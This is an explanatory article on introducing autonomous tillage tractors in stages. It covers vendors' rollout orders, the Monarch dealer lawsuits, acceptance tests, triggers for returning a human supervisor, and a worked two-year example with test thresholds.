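Nobody knows how many near misses on farm machines correspond to one injury, so a count of near misses can't be converted into an accident rate. The machine's log also omits people it never detected, so the farm needs reports from those people as well, or a separate camera whose video someone reviews. People may stop reporting if each report returns the tractor to an earlier stage of supervision and makes extra work for the person who reported.

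### How AGCO, Sabanto and Kubota have ordered the tasks

AGCO's OutRun kit started with the grain cart, the trailer that takes grain from the combine to a truck. PTx's *OutRun Harvest with Autonomous Technology* (2025) describes a version in which the combine driver calls the cart from an iPad, and the cart lines up under the combine's unloading auger while both machines move. The tractor pulling the cart slows when it detects an object, stops if the object stays, and alerts the combine driver if necessary. A person still has to unload the cart into the truck.

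This driving job is difficult because the tractor can travel at 15 miles an hour (24 km/h), at which the earlier formula gives a stopping distance of almost 15 metres. But the combine driver is in the same field and already watches the cart while unloading, so the arrangement belongs to stage 3. With tillage, AGCO let the supervisor leave the field, but the tractor no longer had to meet a combine. Making the job easier as the supervisor moves farther away is a sensible way to limit the added risk.

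After a year of field trials, AGCO replaced the satellite receiver and switched communication between the two machines from a separate radio to Starlink, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Agco autonomous farm equipment rig ready for limited release* (2025). Trial hours with the old radio are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the new link is.

The release dates moved too. In February 2025, *NEW Autonomous Tillage Solution* (2025) announced tillage for that year and spreading for 2026. By March 2026, only grain carts and tillage were supported for the year, according to AgriNews' *PTx Trimble OutRun wins Davidson Prize for Agriculture Innovation* (2026). PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit* now also lists rolling and harrowing, and lets any number of harvesters in a field call a cart, whereas the 2025 version paired one cart with one combine. A farm should plan around tasks that are already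 commercially available.

According to Food Industry Network's *OutRun tillage automation system released* (2026), OutRun works with any brand of tillage implement up to about 55 feet wide, a limit set by its cameras' view. "Any brand" means that the tractor can pull and operate the implement, but each implement still changes the braking distance and blocks a different part of the cameras' view.

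In Precision Farming Dealer's *Farmers Gain Trust in Autonomy with PTx OutRun Retrofit Kit*, Bill Lehmkuhl of Precision Agri Services, a dealer who has tried the kit with a seeder, mentions a few early glitches but nothing major. PTx's Mike Schlitt compares autonomy to high-speed planting, which farmers adopt only once they have seen it work. Most farmers will probably come to trust autonomy the same way, but a few good days can create that trust long before there is enough evidence to pass a gate.

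Sabanto followed a different order. According to Precision Farming Dealer, it sold first to sod farms, although its main interest was always row crops. Sod is a forgiving crop to start with because short grass doesn't hide people and a missed strip is easy to mow again. Jake Warford, who works for a dealer, told Farm Equipment that Sabanto's philosophy is "crawl, walk, run" and that "right now we're walking." He said the kit's main uses were tillage and mowing, but that he had also planted cover crops and wheat with it in 2023.

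Corn followed on Pottinger's farm in 2026. Precision Farming Dealer's *Sabanto and Leaps by Bayer Announce Oversubscribed Series B Financing* describes links to planter monitors from Precision Planting and DICKEY-john, which supply missing information that a planting gate requires. A Sabanto tractor can now pull Verdant Robotics' SharpShooter, which identifies individual plants and weeds and treats only those that need it, according to Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026). When different companies supply the tractor's autonomy and the implement, the farm should block a nozzle and see whether the tractor stops, because each company may have assumed that the other would handle a blockage.

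Kubota and Agtonomy included spraying much earlier. *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program* (Martin, 2026) reports that their pilot now extends to the M5L, a low tractor for orchards and nut groves, with spraying, mowing and cultivation among its expected jobs. Including spraying early takes the driver away from the spray sooner, but the tractor then works among trees that can hide people. A grower who joins such a pilot should ask which results would lead the companies to release the product and which would make them stop.

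### Why tillage is easier to release than spraying or harvest

Most of tillage's advantages concern the work itself:

| | Tillage | Spraying | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a second pass correct a fault? | Often | Not an overdose or drift | Not grain already on the ground |
| Does a crop hide people? | Usually not | Often | Yes, until the machine cuts it |
| What does the machine need during the job? | Fuel | Fuel, water and chemical | Fuel, carts and trucks |
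| What can a sudden stop do? | Lose time | Leave a missed or double-dosed strip | Hold up every other machine |
| What can go wrong outside the field? | Dust | Chemical on a neighbour's crop or garden | Trucks meeting traffic at the gate |

A cultivator can break a buried pipe, and tilling wet soil can damage its structure for years. A tillage tractor is also as likely to kill someone it hits as any other tractor of the same weight. The stopping conditions should therefore be as strict for tillage as for other jobs, though the conditions for work quality and information are easier to meet.

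There is also a commercial reason for the human to step back. In *PTx Expands Autonomous Farming Tech with New OutRun Tillage Updates* (Murphy, 2026), Darcy Cook of PTx says that tillage delays planting in spring and becomes a lower priority in autumn because everyone is busy harvesting. A driverless tractor can till while people plant or harvest. But the farm then wants autonomous tillage most when its supervisor has the least time. If the only person who can answer alerts is driving the combine, the farm doesn't meet the response condition for stage 4.

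### The Monarch dealers and the case for acceptance tests

Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealership, bought ten of Monarch's electric tractors to sell. It paid $773,088 and received five in April 2024 and five in June 2025, according to *Monarch Tractor sued over tractors that were ‘unable to operate autonomously’*. Burks sued Monarch in autumn 2025. It claims that Monarch had described the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time," according to Farm Equipment's *Electric Tractor Innovator Monarch Tractors Is Sued by Dealer, Lays Off Staff*. The complaint alleges that the tractors couldn't work autonomously when they arrived, and that Monarch's sales staff later admitted, partly in writing, that the tractors couldn't work autonomously indoors.

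Two dealers in Washington State filed similar suits that December. One alleged that the tractors "did not perform as represented", according to Law360's *Farmers Equipment Company v. Zimeno Inc* (2025). Monarch denied the allegations in all three cases, but its lawyers then withdrew because it would no longer pay them, Pleasanton Weekly reported. A court may therefore never establish how well the tractors worked.

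Chuck Baresich of Haggerty AgRobotics, Monarch's Canadian distributor, said in The Western Producer's *Monarch electric tractor’s future in Canada unclear as Caterpillar takes over* that the American problems came mostly from dairy farms that wanted the tractors to push feed inside barns. This required an indoor positioning system that Monarch had not developed. Haggerty, which had not used its tractors this way, had a different experience. Monarch began offering autonomous feed pushing to dairies only in 2025, and only for outdoor lanes, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor Releases Statement Following Reports of Shutting Down*.

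The accounts are compatible if the tractors worked in some places but not in others. "Autonomous" is too vague for a contract unless the contract also states the operating domain. An *acceptance test*, which the machine must pass before the buyer accepts it, turns that domain into something both sides can check. For a tillage tractor, the contract could specify:

- the fields, implements, speeds, light and weather in which the tractor must work alone;
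- the tests, on the buyer's own land, and the results that count as a pass;
- how long the seller has to correct a failure;
- how much of the price the buyer keeps back until the tractor passes.

Withholding part of the price is safer than relying on a promised refund. All three dealers alleged that Monarch would not take the tractors back, and a buyer with a good legal claim can still lose its money if the seller cannot pay. Burks might have halved its loss by testing the first five tractors before accepting the other five, if its contract allowed that.

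Passing an acceptance test means that the farm got the machine it paid for. The farm still has to pass its own checks before people step back, because the test can't show whether staff answer alerts or whether the farm's gates stay shut.

### What sends the human back

Moving a tractor to a later stage should require a full gate and a named person's approval. But an employee who thinks something is wrong should be able to return it to an earlier stage immediately, without anyone's permission, and explain later.

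| Trigger | Immediate response | Before moving forward again |
|---|---|---|
| New implement | Stage 2 | Measure the stopping distance; repeat the obstacle and work-quality tests |
| Software update that affects detection, steering or braking | Stage 2 | Get a list of changes; repeat the obstacle tests |
| Light or weather outside the operating domain | Stop, or use a driver | Wait, or test in the new conditions |
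| Unusual number of stops | Stage 3 | Find the cause |
| Near miss | Stop, then stage 2 | Find the cause and add a test for it |
| Supervisor out of practice | Stage 3 | Practise driving, setting the implement and judging stops |
| Supplier closes or switches off its server | Stage 1 | Find out who now maintains the software, then start again at the first driverless gate |

A farm needs a rule for how many false stops should prompt attention, because the number varies by chance. Suppose a tractor averages four false stops in 20 hours. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 2% of the time, so nine is a reasonable trigger. It would also produce none about 2% of the time. Twenty hours without a false stop should therefore prompt a dummy test, because the tractor may have become less sensitive, perhaps after an update.

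Software updates can weaken the evidence from a tractor's earlier hours of operation. A new colour scheme in the app doesn't matter, but a new detection model does, because the tractor may behave differently. The farm can't tell which kind of update it has received unless the manufacturer explains the change. The farm should also be able to postpone an update until it has time for tests, except when the update corrects a dangerous fault.

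Operators lose skill too gradually for anyone to notice from day to day. After two years at stage 4, the former driver may hardly have set a cultivator by hand, and a new employee may never have done so. If the autonomous system fails in a wet autumn, the farm will need that skill at once. Driving manually for about a tenth of the hours, including the first passes in each field, would keep people in practice and let them check the ground.

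A supplier's closure is harder to plan for. Thorpe reports in *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor* that Monarch lost its main manufacturing partner and transferred patents on remote control and obstacle avoidance to Caterpillar, which left the farm equipment market in 2002. Baresich told The Western Producer that if Monarch's server went down, "we'll just run our own software on the tractors." That could keep an owner's expensive machine working, but the new software would come from a different company, and the old test results would no longer apply.

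Before buying a tractor, a farmer should ask which functions stop working without the supplier's server, and whether a person can still drive the tractor normally. The dealer can show this by disconnecting the tractor from the internet.

### A tillage tractor's first two years

A hypothetical 1,000-hectare grain farm has one tractor and a 9-metre cultivator. It cultivates all its land every spring and autumn, which takes about 140 hours each time at 10 km/h. The tractor already has automatic steering, and the farm has bought an autonomy kit for it. The law allows the tractor to run with an empty cab. The thresholds below are illustrative.

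| Condition | To stage 2: operator in the cab | To stage 3: supervisor at the field edge | To stage 4: supervisor in the farm office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date | First spring | First autumn | Second spring |
| Stopping | Stops within 5 metres in 10 of 10 trials on the steepest slope | Detects the dummy in 59 of 59 daylight trials; no late stops in the last 50 hours | No late stops in the last 100 hours; no more than 10 false stops in the last 50 |
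| Work quality | Operator checks depth in every field | Depth within 2 cm in 19 of 20 holes | Detects 10 of 10 staged plugs |
| Information | Log matches the operator's notes | Responds correctly to 10 of 10 staged sensor and signal losses | Test alerts arrive within 30 seconds from every approved field |
| Person's response | Operator has practised taking over | Supervisor wrongly clears none of 30 recorded hazards, mixed with 70 false stops | Someone answers 19 of 20 test alerts within 10 minutes and can reach any field in 30 |
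| Site | No other people in the field | Someone checks the field and shuts the gate before each start | Fields beside the public footpath stay at stage 3 |

In the first spring, the operator rides in the cab for all 140 hours. She brakes once, when a contractor's pickup comes through the gate. The log shows that the tractor had already sent its own stop command, so the farm doesn't count this as a late stop.

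The dummy trials take place in August. On the 41st trial, the tractor fails to detect a dummy lying in front of the right-hand end of the cultivator. With one miss, the set would need 93 trials instead of 59 to support the same 5% limit, and the tractor would still have a known blind spot. The dealer finds a camera pointing slightly too high and corrects it. The farm starts again from the first trial, and this time the tractor detects the dummy in all 59.

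In autumn the supervisor stays at the field edge, where he repairs other machinery between alerts. The tractor works well, but it makes 13 false stops in the last 50 hours, three more than the gate allows. Most come from dust in a side wind. The farm keeps him at the field edge for the first 50 hours of the second spring and changes the direction of work on windy days. False stops drop to six, and the tractor moves to stage 4 for the remaining 90 hours, in daylight and away from the footpath.

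By then the supervisor has spent 190 hours at the field edge. At $30 an hour, that time cost $5,700 if he did nothing else. The tractor has worked 330 hours without a dangerous failure, which alone shows only that the rate is probably below one per 110 hours. The dummy trials support a much lower rate, one per 6,000 hours, if the farm is right that someone gets in the way only once in 300 hours. That guess is the least certain number in the plan. The farm can test it with a cheap wildlife camera at each gate, and if people enter more often, it can lock the gates or go back to stage 3.

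Halfway through the second autumn, a software update arrives that changes how the tractor detects people. The farm postpones it for four days to finish a dry field, then puts the operator back in the cab and repeats the 59 trials over a weekend. The tractor passes and works without her again the following week. In the third spring the farm buys a 12-metre cultivator, which extends a metre and a half further on each side than any test has covered, so the operator returns to the cab and the trials start again.
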